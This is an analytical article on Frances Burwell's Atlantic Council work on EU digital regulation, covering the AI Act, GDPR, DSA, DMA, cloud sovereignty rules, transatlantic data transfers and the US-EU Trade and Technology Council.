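# Frances Burwell on the EU AI Act and transatlantic technology regulation

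## Burwell's career and the European laws in question

Frances G. Burwell is a policy analyst in Washington who works on relations between the United States and the European Union (EU). She is a distinguished fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank that promotes American engagement with allies, and has written about the EU's rules for technology companies since at least 2018. She thinks Europe has every right to regulate its own market, but that both economies lose when the rules shut out foreign companies it could safely trust. She therefore wants the two sides to negotiate their differences.

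*Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this position. Kenneth Propp, her regular co-author, teaches EU law at Georgetown University and was legal counselor at the US mission to the EU from 2011 to 2015. Their report discusses the aim, which has no agreed definition, of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies and governments. They accept special restrictions where a failure would hurt a whole society, as in the security of critical infrastructure. Even there, they would generally allow "trusted vendors", meaning suppliers from any friendly country that meet set security criteria. They think the benefits of letting only European-owned companies supply a service seldom outweigh the drawbacks.

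### Career and affiliations

Burwell trained in political science and international relations, earning a master's degree from Oxford and a doctorate from the University of Maryland. She ran Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies before she joined the Atlantic Council. According to the Council's *Frances Burwell* page, she directed its Program on Transatlantic Relations, served as interim director of its Global Business and Economics Program, and was vice president for European Union and Special Initiatives until January 2017. She now directs the Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative, which makes recommendations on US-EU digital policy.

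The same page lists two outside roles, a seat on the advisory board of Allied for Startups, an advocacy network for young companies, and a position as senior director at McLarty Associates, a consultancy. The second title looks out of date, because McLarty Associates' *Frances G. Burwell* page lists her as managing director and head of research, and she was already a managing director in March 2024. The firm describes its business as commercial diplomacy. According to Best in Brussels' *McLarty Associates* (2026), an entry in a directory of public affairs firms, it helps companies, non-profits and universities with policy problems abroad and has had a Brussels office since 2017. Burwell advises its clients on the EU.

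Presumably, some of those clients have money at stake in the rules she writes about, and many would benefit from an open European market. But the biographies do not name the clients or suggest that any of them paid for or shaped her reports. It makes sense to check her claims against those of people without the same interests, as one would with a European official defending European law.

### How the EU makes and enforces its digital laws

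Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can each amend the draft. It becomes law only when both approve the same text.

The recent changes to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, went through each of these steps. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital laws. Parliament and Council failed to agree in April 2026 but struck a deal in May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The full Parliament and the Council formally adopted the text in June, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The process took eight months, compared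 with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

The four laws at the centre of Burwell's work are all EU regulations, which means they bind companies directly in every member state without needing national laws to put them into effect.

The oldest of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to collect such data, must tell people that it is doing so, and may keep the data only as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR also binds companies outside Europe that sell to people there or track their behaviour. Organisations may send personal data to countries outside Europe only if it stays properly protected, a condition that led to the long transatlantic dispute over data transfers.

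National authorities enforce the GDPR very unevenly. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, report that in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten. These numbers come from the regulators' joint annual report. Zenner and Koomen also write that the Irish authority, which has the main responsibility for supervising most big American platforms, turns away 99.93 percent of the complaints it receives without ruling on their merits. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from noyb, a campaign group that files many such complaints itself.

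The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks to society. Other laws define what content is illegal, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the DSA, while the DSA sets the procedures for detecting, flagging and removing it. Marketplaces must verify who their sellers are, and platforms may not use designs that trick people into, for example, buying a subscription. The DSA applies to every online intermediary that serves users in the EU, wherever the company is based, though the Council of the EU notes that very small platforms are exempt from most of the duties.

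The strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Council of the EU counts 23 platforms and two search engines in this group. These services must assess every year what harms they might cause. The Commission supervises them itself and leaves smaller services to national regulators, an arrangement meant to avoid the GDPR's patchwork. It has also used this power on AI, opening an investigation into X's Grok tool in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

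The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and the Commission enforces them. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission has to prove after the event that a company abused a dominant position, which can take a very long time. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for bundling its Media Player with Windows, and the two were still in dispute over compliance in 2012. American officials count the DMA and the DSA among Europe's trade barriers. The law firm Steptoe writes that Europeans see the DMA as protecting consumers and guarding against an American "chokehold" on Europe's digital sphere.

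The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The omnibus added the ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The next tier is high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. Providers of these systems will have to assess risks, use good data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the omnibus delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. Chatbots must tell users that they are machines, and deepfakes need labels. The Act adds no rules for spam filters, video games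 and most other software.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, which include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market, so it covers American developers as well as European ones.

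Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. National authorities oversee most other systems. The maximum fine under the Act is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned AI practice, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum at 6 percent under the DSA and 4 percent under the GDPR.

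### The 2018 case for engaging Europe

Three of these four laws did not yet exist when Burwell first set out her case at length. She addressed *Making America First in the Digital Economy* (Burwell, 2018) to the first Trump administration in May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect. The United States and the EU were already at odds over steel tariffs and the Iran nuclear deal. She borrowed the president's slogan for her title and argued from American self-interest throughout.

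Her first reason for engaging Europe was the size of its market. The EU accounted for almost half of American digital trade, and the United States ran a surplus of $71 billion on it in 2015. Facebook had a larger share of its subscribers in Europe (17.3 percent) than in North America (13.3 percent).

The second reason was that Europe had become what she called a "regulatory superpower". A company that sells everywhere often finds it simpler to follow the strictest large market's rules in all its operations than to operate differently in each region. The EU also asks its trading partners to adopt its approach, and it makes transfers of personal data depend on the receiving country's protections. European rules therefore affect American companies at home even if the US government opposes them. Burwell reasoned that if the United States stays out of the discussion, Europe's heavier style of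 regulation may become the global norm, or China and Russia may fill the gap with their own rules.

She added that American officials should get involved early, while positions can still change. Once the EU institutions have reached a compromise among themselves, nobody wants to reopen it.

Burwell anticipated the objection that a government in favour of deregulation should not help write regulations. She answered that the EU would regulate anyway, and that one European rule is often easier on companies than 28 national ones (the United Kingdom was then still a member). The first point has held up well, but the second looks weaker now that companies can face many EU laws at once. Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws, with 315 bodies to enforce them, and point out that TikTok's recommendation system alone must satisfy the DSA, the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's audiovisual rules. The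 report also asserts that early American engagement could moderate European policy, but gives no example of a European law that American officials had softened in this way.

Burwell put forward six proposals, and chose subjects on which neither side had yet settled its position:

- compatible cybersecurity standards for internet-connected devices;
- joint work against terrorist and criminal use of the internet, including quicker access for police to electronic evidence held across the Atlantic;
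- coordinated approaches to blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin;
- an agreement on simple e-commerce rules, such as electronic signatures and contracts, mainly for the benefit of small firms;
- talks between the Commission's competition department and the US Justice Department on what counts as anticompetitive behaviour in digital markets;
- a US-EU Digital Council, with one chair in the White House and the other working for the Commission's president.

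The last was the most ambitious. Burwell wanted such senior chairs because digital policy involves so many departments that no single one could speak for its government. She wrote that the council did not need to take decisions and would be useful enough if it caught disputes early. Here she mentions artificial intelligence only as one more topic the council might discuss. She proposed such a council again in May 2021, and later that year the two governments set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and working groups. She later described it as an EU proposal that the Biden administration accepted, so there is little basis for crediting her with it.

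Burwell still favored negotiation after her hopes for the partnership faded. By March 2025 she had turned to advising the European side. In *The art of the transatlantic deal*, Burwell (2025) told European leaders to stop relying on a strategic partnership with Washington and to seek separate deals on matters such as car tariffs, natural gas and digital trade.

All of this is policy analysis. Burwell works from laws, court rulings, official statements, other people's statistics, and conversations with officials, some of whom read a draft of the 2018 report. She runs no experiments or statistical studies. Her method suits questions about what a law requires or what negotiators might accept, but is much less useful for showing what would have happened if Washington had engaged earlier or stayed away. The statistics she cites also vary in quality. For the digital share of the American economy,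 she gives estimates from 6 percent, by a trade association of internet companies, to 33 percent, by the consultancy Accenture, and says that nobody measures it well.

Burwell acknowledges Google's financial support for the 2018 report, while the Atlantic Council says that donors do not determine its conclusions. The funding is relevant to her discussion of the Commission's €2.42 billion fine against Google in 2017, where she doubts that the company's promotion of its own shopping service had reduced competition from Amazon and other retailers. In the same pages, however, she gives evidence against a common complaint from American industry that Europe uses competition law to single out American firms. She found that 46 of the 358 companies in the Commission's antitrust and cartel decisions between 2010 and 2016, or about 13 percent, were American. That count covers every industry, so it shows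 little about technology companies in particular, and she concedes that their case is more complicated than the statistics suggest.

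## Digital sovereignty and transatlantic data transfers

Burwell and Propp have written three reports on digital sovereignty, in June 2020, October 2022 and January 2026. Their basic position stayed the same, but they came to expect more exclusion of foreign companies. In 2020 they were unsure whether Europe would exclude them. In 2022 they tried to persuade it not to, and by 2026 they assumed some exclusion would happen and advised on how far it should go.

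In the 2020 report, the Atlantic Council thanked Google for its support, and in the 2022 report it thanked Google and Amazon Web Services. Both companies sell cloud services (storage and computing power rented over the internet) and would lose business if Europe reserved such contracts for its own firms.

### From "Fortress Europe" to a search for independence

In the subtitle of their 2020 Atlantic Council report, *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp asked whether Europe was building "Fortress Europe" or preparing for a new world. A fortress would mean rules that favour European companies over foreign ones. In the new world of broken supply chains, Chinese investment and American tariffs, Europe might reasonably want more capacity of its own. They left the question open, partly because the Commission had not yet written most of the laws and partly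 because its members disagreed. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, denied that sovereignty was protectionist but wanted European companies to come first in using European data. His colleague Margrethe Vestager thought companies had to face competition at home to succeed abroad.

They looked for signs of a fortress in five areas:

- **Government purchasing and 5G networks.** Germany had cancelled a contract with the American company Verizon in 2014 for fear of US spying. Yet many governments kept buying from China's Huawei because it was cheap, even though Europe's own Ericsson and Nokia would have gained most from its exclusion.
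- **Cloud services.** Many countries required certain data to stay on their territory. Such a rule can help a bank regulator reach records in a crisis, or it can simply guarantee customers to a weaker local supplier.
- **Data and AI.** The Commission's first plans for AI rules seemed modest, but much could change before they became law.
- **Digital taxes.** France's 3 percent tax on large platforms fell almost entirely on American companies.
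- **Privacy.** The GDPR had already shown how far European rules could reach into other countries.

They guessed that the coming rules would do less harm than some people feared but would not make Europe a leader in data.

Burwell and Propp (2022) found in *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* that, by late 2022, sovereignty had come to mean public support for European technology, an ambition to set the world's standards, and limits on foreign companies in the European market. The DSA and DMA had not proved openly discriminatory, and Burwell and Propp's concern had shifted to cloud services, cybersecurity and industrial data.

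Gaia-X was the best-known attempt to support European cloud companies. France and Germany launched it in 2019, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google were on their way to 70 percent of the European cloud market. It aimed to set common technical standards so that customers could move their data freely between many smaller providers, rather than to produce one European giant. More than 300 organisations joined, including the American companies and China's Huawei and Alibaba, though only companies with European headquarters could sit on the board. Scaleway, a French provider, left in protest at the foreign influence. In 2022 Gaia-X published criteria for three levels of service, and the top level required a provider to keep all data in the EU and have no controlling foreign shareholder. By 2026, Burwell and Propp judged that Gaia-X had produced mainly standards and labels and had not changed the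 market.

France went further with SecNumCloud, which its cybersecurity agency launched in 2016 to certify the security of cloud providers. The government made the certificate compulsory for providers that serve its agencies or private operators of essential services. Under the version in force since March 2022, a foreign company can take part only as a minority partner in a joint venture or by licensing its technology to a certified local firm. The stated aim is to make providers "immune to any extra-EU regulation". At the time of the 2022 report, France had certified five services from three companies, all French.

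France then pressed for similar terms in an EU-wide certificate. Seven countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland, questioned the need for them. A leaked 2023 draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency included limits on foreign ownership. A Belgian compromise dropped those limits in 2024, but as of January 2026 the agency had still not issued a final version.

In 2022 Burwell and Propp objected that France was equating trust with immunity from foreign law. That standard excludes Chinese firms, but also American, Japanese and Canadian ones, and even European firms that operate abroad. They wanted Europe to take the matter to the Trade and Technology Council. Eventually, they wanted democracies to agree on digital rules and a way to settle disputes, similar to what they had done for trade in goods.

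The 2026 report describes a more hostile relationship. Burwell and Propp claim that the second Trump administration has sped up Europe's search for independence by threatening tariffs over European digital rules and by briefly suspending intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early 2025. They write that even Europe's most pro-American leaders had come to doubt that the United States was reliable, and that the debate had moved from whether to restrict foreign companies to how much and in which sectors.

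American hostility seems to have sped up Europe's push for digital sovereignty, but it was not the only cause. France tightened SecNumCloud while Biden was US president and the US and Europe were cooperating closely on sanctions against Russia. The EU had also created a senior post for "tech sovereignty" before Trump returned to office. The pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and Europe's weak technology sector also contributed.

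### Data transfers after Snowden

The dispute over personal data predates all of these reports. For years, the Safe Harbor arrangement was supposed to give data sent to the United States the protection that EU law requires. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Europeans' communications in bulk. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist who later founded noyb, argued that data sent to the United States could not be safe under such surveillance. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2015 and struck down Safe Harbor.

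The two governments replaced it with Privacy Shield, which described the limits on American surveillance and gave Europeans modest new ways to complain. In July 2020 the court struck that down too, in the judgment known as Schrems II. It found that Europeans still had too little protection from US surveillance and no adequate means of redress.

More than 5,300 companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers. Most turned to standard contractual clauses, privacy terms approved in advance by EU authorities. But the court had cast doubt on the clauses too, and regulators wanted extra safeguards such as encryption. Schrems's group then filed over a hundred complaints. In 2022 the Austrian authority ruled that a health website could not use Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visitors, because US intelligence might access the data. Google replied that in 15 years it had never received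 a demand from US intelligence for such data. Burwell and Propp complained that regulators would not tolerate even a theoretical risk. They have a point about proportion, but Google's record does not settle the legal question, because the court had also asked what Europeans could do if their data were misused.

In December 2020, Burwell advised the incoming Biden administration in the Atlantic Council's *Engaging Europe*. She warned that strict enforcement of Schrems II could be an enormous blow to the transatlantic economy. She urged the administration to decide quickly what it wanted from digital policy, then discuss privacy with the EU alongside competition, data management and digital taxes. She also recommended lobbying national governments directly, since they vote on EU laws.

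The court had objected to American surveillance law, so the United States had to change its own rules before the two sides could negotiate a replacement. It promised to limit intelligence agencies' access to data to what is "necessary and proportionate", the European legal standard, and to create a tribunal for Europeans' complaints. On that basis, the two sides concluded the Data Privacy Framework in 2023.

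Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in court. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against him, rejecting his claim that the complaints tribunal lacked independence and accepting the American safeguards on bulk collection. Latombe appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice, which had not ruled as of January 2026. Schrems was considering his own challenge and pointed out that the Trump administration had acted against the independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the Federal Trade Commission. Burwell and Propp say the framework has stabilised matters "at least for the time being". A stronger claim would be hard to justify while the appeal is undecided, especially since the Court of Justice has already struck down two such arrangements.

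### The CLOUD Act and electronic evidence

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order any cloud provider with a presence in the United States to hand over data for a criminal case, even if the data is on a server in Europe. Belgium and several other EU countries give their own police similar powers, but Europeans tend to see the American law as uniquely intrusive. European politicians who ask for providers that are immune to foreign law often have the CLOUD Act in mind.

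The Act also allows the US government to sign agreements with other countries that let each side's investigators request evidence directly from the other's companies. This is much quicker than the traditional route through both governments. Britain signed the first agreement, and by late 2024 its agencies had made more than 20,000 requests. The EU authorised talks on an agreement in 2019, but they began in earnest only after it passed its own law on electronic evidence in 2023. The Trump administration later paused the talks without giving a reason. Burwell and Propp suspect it thought the benefits would go mostly to Europe, because American companies hold most of the data.

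They want the talks finished. An agreement would spare companies from having to break one side's law to obey the other's, and would weaken the case for forcing data to stay in Europe. They think the agreement and the Data Privacy Framework would together remove much of the political tension over access to data.

That may be too hopeful, because such an agreement would cover criminal evidence and would not address a US order to cut off a service. These agreements can also cause new disputes, as Britain's did. In 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to weaken the encryption on its products worldwide, which could have let British agencies use the agreement to request previously unreadable data. After Washington protested, Britain withdrew the demand as it applied to American customers. Burwell and Propp expect the United States to want similar protection for Americans' data in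 any deal with the EU.

### Ownership requirements and trusted vendors

Most of the 2026 report's advice depends on distinguishing rules about a supplier's conduct from rules about its ownership. Any company can comply with conduct rules, such as requirements to store data in Europe or limit who can see it. Amazon, for example, can build a data centre in Frankfurt, but it cannot meet a European ownership requirement, so it cannot offer a SecNumCloud-qualified service in its own right.

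Burwell and Propp think ownership requirements are rarely worthwhile because these rules can exclude the most capable companies, which raises costs and may leave users less secure. The United States also has such rules, but mainly in defence. To handle classified material, a foreign company must set up an American company with American managers and staff, but most government contracts don't involve anything that sensitive.

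They make seven recommendations:

- Keep Europe competitive. Paying more for a worse product because it is European should be rare.
- Tone down the rhetoric on both sides.
- Use legal agreements, such as the Data Privacy Framework and a deal on electronic evidence, to reduce the need for restrictions.
- Fence off sensitive areas where necessary, but admit trusted vendors from allied countries.
- Limit sovereignty requirements to sectors where a failure would hurt the whole society or economy.
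- Fit the type of requirement to the sector and the circumstances.
- Apply the rules in the same way in every member state.

Their model for trusted vendors is FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services. It has three levels, low, moderate and high, with stricter security criteria for more sensitive data. Foreign companies can qualify. Individual agencies may add conditions, so an intelligence agency can set stricter requirements than a parks department.

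Burwell and Propp would judge a system by what happens if it fails or someone breaks in, as three invented cases illustrate. A breach of a classified defence system could kill people and lose a war, so an ownership requirement is justified. If a hospital network lost its patient records, treatment could stop across a region, and a leak could never be undone. That seems to call for a trusted vendor, with strict rules on where the records are stored and who can read them. If a parking app fails, drivers are annoyed and the city loses a day's fees, so the GDPR and ordinary security rules are enough, and the city should buy the best app at the best price.

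The hospital is the hard case because the answer depends on whom one trusts. To judge trust, Burwell and Propp suggest the criteria in the EU's 2020 guidance on 5G networks. These include how close a company is to its government, whether that government is democratically accountable, whether it has a data protection agreement with the EU, and whether it can put pressure on the EU. The guidance was aimed at China, but an American company might not pass easily today. The US government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and the data agreement is under appeal. Burwell and Propp also mention a proposal to base trust on NATO membership. That would include American companies but exclude those from Japan and South Korea, which they name as partners.

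### The case for European ownership

Supporters of stricter rules cite Europe's dependence on foreign technology. A 2025 European Parliament report estimated that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In 2021 three American companies had 65 percent of the EU's cloud market, and European companies had less than 16 percent.

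Dependence on this scale gives another government power over Europe. The greatest fear is of a "kill switch", an order from Washington that would force American cloud companies to stop serving European customers. Hospitals, banks and ministries could lose their systems within hours. This came to seem more plausible after the United States cut off intelligence to Ukraine and reportedly threatened its access to the Starlink satellite network during talks over minerals. Microsoft has promised to fight any such order in court, but a lawsuit can take years, and hospitals could not go that long without their systems.

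The best argument for SecNumCloud is that rules on conduct do not remove a foreign state's power over its companies. The CLOUD Act applies to data in Frankfurt if an American company holds it, and a security certificate does not release that company from obeying its own government. The Biden administration openly described the worldwide spread of American digital services as a national advantage in gathering intelligence. If the danger comes from a state's power over its companies, it makes sense to consider who owns them.

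Supporters of a "Eurostack", the industrial side of the same argument, want Europe to be able to supply every layer of its digital infrastructure, from cables and computing hardware to software and cloud services. They argue that European companies lag because they never had enough customers to grow, and that governments could provide those customers. According to Burwell and Propp, an open letter that many European companies signed in March 2025 asked for more support for a Eurostack without restricting foreign companies' access.

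The 80 percent figure combines all foreign countries and very different goods, so it shows that Europe buys a lot abroad but not how dangerous any one purchase is. European ownership doesn't guarantee protection from American law, because a European company that does business in the United States can be subject to it too. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded in 2024 that it was too late for Europe to build systematic rivals to the big American cloud companies.

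Burwell and Propp's position is weakest on the kill switch, which they treat as a small risk that American companies have tried to address. Their trusted-vendor system would test whether a company is secure and well behaved, but Washington could still order a company that passed to cut off a hospital's service. Even so, a full ownership requirement may be stricter than necessary. A hospital could keep using an American service if it had a working backup with a European provider to switch to after a cut-off.

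### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In January 2026, Burwell and Propp could not tell which approach the Commission would choose for its planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission was reportedly considering a test of "European effective control", which sounded like an ownership requirement. It presented the proposed act on 3 June 2026.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to expand computing capacity, including through special zones where data centres would get faster permits. Its sovereignty provisions cover cloud services that public bodies buy. According to Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, these provisions set up four assurance levels and provide for risk assessments. In outline, the scheme is close to what Burwell and Propp wanted, and it resembles FedRAMP but has one more level.

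The American side was not reassured. CCIA, a trade association that represents large American technology companies, sets out its objections in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, while most of those who call it discriminatory come from outside the EU. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies that want to sell more cloud services, welcomed the common sovereignty criteria and asked for requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate".

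Warso and Irion make the opposite complaint, as they think the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo. They favour using public contracts to build an open European alternative. In their view, the Act treats dependence as an information security problem, when the real issue is reliance on a few foreign providers. They also object to a legal threshold, based on "the preservation of public order", that narrows the reach of the rules.

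These criticisms are compatible, since a law can contain discriminatory rules and still change little in practice. Much will depend on how many contracts public bodies place in the upper levels. Burwell and Propp will have got most of what they asked for if public bodies reserve those levels for systems like the defence example, but the Act will come much closer to the fortress they worried about in 2020 if ordinary office software is included too.

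EU law currently makes price the main criterion in public contracts. Burwell and Propp expected the Commission to propose revising this law during 2026, and saw the revision as a key way to impose sovereignty requirements well beyond the cloud.

The Act was still going through the legislative process in November 2026 and may become stricter. That month, lawmakers were pushing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

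## Platform rules and the Trade and Technology Council

Burwell proposes regular talks between senior officials to address conflicts like the one over cloud services. She suggested a US-EU digital council in 2018, and in May 2021 she set out how it might run. The Biden administration was then four months old and had no settled digital policy, while the Commission had already proposed the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act.

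### The Digital Council proposal

In December 2020, the EU had proposed a Trade and Technology Council (TTC) to deal with trade barriers, technical standards and supply chains, plus a separate dialogue on the responsibilities of online platforms. Burwell (2021), in *Proposal for a US-EU Digital Council*, objected that this left it unclear where data transfers, platform regulation and digital taxes would be discussed. She wanted one council to cover all of them.

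Burwell thought separate channels fail partly because Washington divides the work among several agencies. The State Department handles multilateral diplomacy, the US Trade Representative handles trade, and the Commerce Department led the talks on data transfers. None of them can give orders to an independent agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Earlier talks between the US Trade Representative and the European Commission's trade department had suffered because neither could get the rest of its own bureaucracy to cooperate. Separate channels also make it harder to bargain across subjects, such as by making concessions on digital taxes in return for progress on data transfers.

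Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's lead on digital policy, was the obvious choice to lead the European side. Burwell named the secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative for the American side, but as in 2018 she also wanted someone close to the president. She suggested the head of the National Economic Council or even Ron Klain, Biden's chief of staff and a former technology investor. The council would meet about once a year, set a general direction, assign specific problems to specialists and check whether they had solved them. Legislators, companies and consumer groups would be able to meet with its members.

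Burwell admitted that transatlantic forums have a poor record. Dialogues for consumers, legislators and businesses had all become inactive, as had a regulatory forum from the Bush and Obama years. Her best counterexample was the EU-US Energy Council, which met under US presidents of both parties but never settled EU-US differences on climate change.

Google helped fund the Atlantic Council's Europe Center, which published the proposal, and also wanted a forum of this kind. In *The U.S. and Europe should launch a trade and technology council*, Google asked each side to consult the other before taking steps that would harm transatlantic technology trade, and gave the DMA as an example. Burwell's council would have had a wider agenda, but one of the center's funders clearly stood to gain from it.

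The two governments announced the TTC at a summit in June 2021 and held its first meeting in Pittsburgh that September. According to the German Marshall Fund's *TTC in Context*, the TTC had ten working groups, on subjects from export controls to platform regulation. Its chairs included Vestager and all three American cabinet members Burwell had named. But none of the chairs came from the White House, and the subjects Burwell had worried about mostly stayed outside the TTC. Competition policy went to a separate dialogue, other officials negotiated data transfers, and digital taxes remained with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

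### What the TTC could and could not do

American business hoped the TTC would address the platform laws. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce saw "tremendous promise" in a strategic dialogue and described the DMA as a "regulatory straitjacket" for a handful of American companies. Some Europeans advised against trying. *Reality bytes*, published by the Centre for European Reform, a London think tank, and written soon after the June summit, recommended leaving regulatory harmonisation aside and working where both sides could realistically compromise.

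The TTC roughly followed that advice. Burwell (2022), in *Chasing Transatlantic Alignment on Digital Issues*, traced how platform regulation faded from its agenda over three meetings. In Pittsburgh, the ministers promised to cooperate on harmful content, disinformation and the market power of platforms. At the second meeting, near Paris, they narrowed this to matters such as researchers' access to platform data and the protection of children. After the third, in College Park, Maryland, in December 2022, they said little about platforms beyond endorsing a general declaration on the future of the internet. When a dispute became serious, the two sides tended to set up a special task force outside the TTC.

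In April 2023 Burwell assessed the TTC again, this time with Andrea G. Rodríguez, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels. In *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, Burwell and Rodríguez (2023) credited it with support for human rights defenders online, a joint roadmap on AI, and closer positions on supply chains and export controls. The last of these may have mattered most. In *Major changes are coming to the EU's digital landscape*, Tréhu (2022) also found that working relationships formed in the TTC helped officials quickly coordinate sanctions and export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine. The digital results were less concrete. The internet declaration, for example, is not binding, and Burwell and Rodríguez wondered whether it would ever lead to benchmarks for judging its signatories.

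They thought the TTC worked best on problems the two sides could solve without changing their laws, but that the companies and other outside groups whose support it needed wanted it to tackle regulation. The TTC had succeeded where the two sides shared a goal, felt threatened by the same outsiders (usually China or Russia) and had not yet written rules. The DSA and DMA did not meet the last condition because the Commission had proposed both before the TTC existed, and governments seldom rewrite a pending law because a foreign partner dislikes it.

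Burwell and Rodríguez made five recommendations:

- treat AI as a test case, and agree on compatible definitions before the AI Act fixed Europe's;
- take up other subjects where the two sides' values and rules were converging, such as cybersecurity;
- try one or two "moonshots", such as a joint approach to the metaverse or to crowded satellite orbits;
- have the special task forces report to the TTC's chairs, including the one on American green subsidies;
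- carry the results into international bodies with other friendly governments.

Only the AI test case and the oversight of task forces deal directly with the dilemma. A joint policy on the metaverse would have given the TTC more of the work it already did well, but would not have helped a company worried about the DMA. Burwell's more senior Digital Council would probably not have done better either, because the EU was unwilling to reopen its legislation and a White House chair could not have changed that.

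In 2023 Burwell and Rodríguez warned that the TTC would depend on business support if the 2024 presidential election weakened its political backing, and that it would lose this support unless it addressed regulation. The TTC's ministers met in April 2024, and Donald Trump won the election that November. By March 2025 Burwell thought the new administration was unlikely to copy a forum that had taken up so much of several cabinet members' time.

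Events fit the warning, but they do not show that the dilemma ended the TTC. Burwell herself pointed out that Biden had accepted the TTC partly to affirm the relationship with Europe, which Trump had no wish to do. Trump might have dropped the TTC even if it had been much more successful. The quarrels of 2025 support their diagnosis better, because the two laws that the TTC had not addressed were then among Washington's main complaints about Europe.

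### Unequal effects and the question of intent

Burwell was fairly hopeful about these laws at first. In March 2021 she thought they might give the two sides room to set global rules together, depending on how Europe put them into practice (Atlantic Council, *Burwell discusses the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act*, 2021). That June she and Propp called for serious negotiation on competition policy, data transfers and digital taxes (Atlantic Council, *Burwell and Propp in the National Interest*, 2021). In January 2022 Burwell, Propp and Skroejer observed that Europe had failed to produce its own Facebook or Google and had put its energy into regulating instead (The National Interest, *Will Europe Become a True Digital Power?*). They called 2022 the "make or break" year for the TTC.

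Burwell and Propp give their most developed view in the 2026 report. They write that EU rules were bound to affect American companies most, because those companies supply the overwhelming majority of digital services in Europe. They acknowledge that some politicians wanted this result. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, openly wanted to counter the dominance of American firms. Others thought Europe could offer a better-regulated alternative. Burwell and Propp maintain that Europe and the United States may each regulate their own markets as they see fit, but they think the DSA's lack of definitions leaves room for abuse.

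The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes a much harder line. Its *EU Regulatory Actions Against US Tech Companies Are a De Facto Tariff* (2025) argues that rules can work like a tariff even when their wording is neutral. The DMA applies to companies above certain revenue and user thresholds, and the first six to cross them were five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and China's ByteDance. On this view, trade negotiators should treat the burden like a tax on imports. Portuese, a witness before the House Judiciary Committee, also called the DMA a protectionist tool, although he credited it with some narrow benefits, such as changes to app store rules.

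This complaint did not begin with Trump. In June 2021, Biden's National Security Council urged the EU to avoid "protectionist" policies aimed at American companies, as Guha Majumder (2021) reported in *US Expresses Discomfort Against EU Tech Policies Targeting American Tech Giants*.

The charge of censorship is mainly about the DSA. Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee called it an "anti-speech, Big Brother law" in July 2025. They cited an August 2024 letter in which Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, warned Elon Musk's platform X about an interview it was about to host with Trump. Breton suggested that the interview's effects could spill over into Europe and lead to measures under the DSA. The staff also cited a French police request that X remove an American account's post blaming France's immigration and citizenship policies for a terrorist attack.

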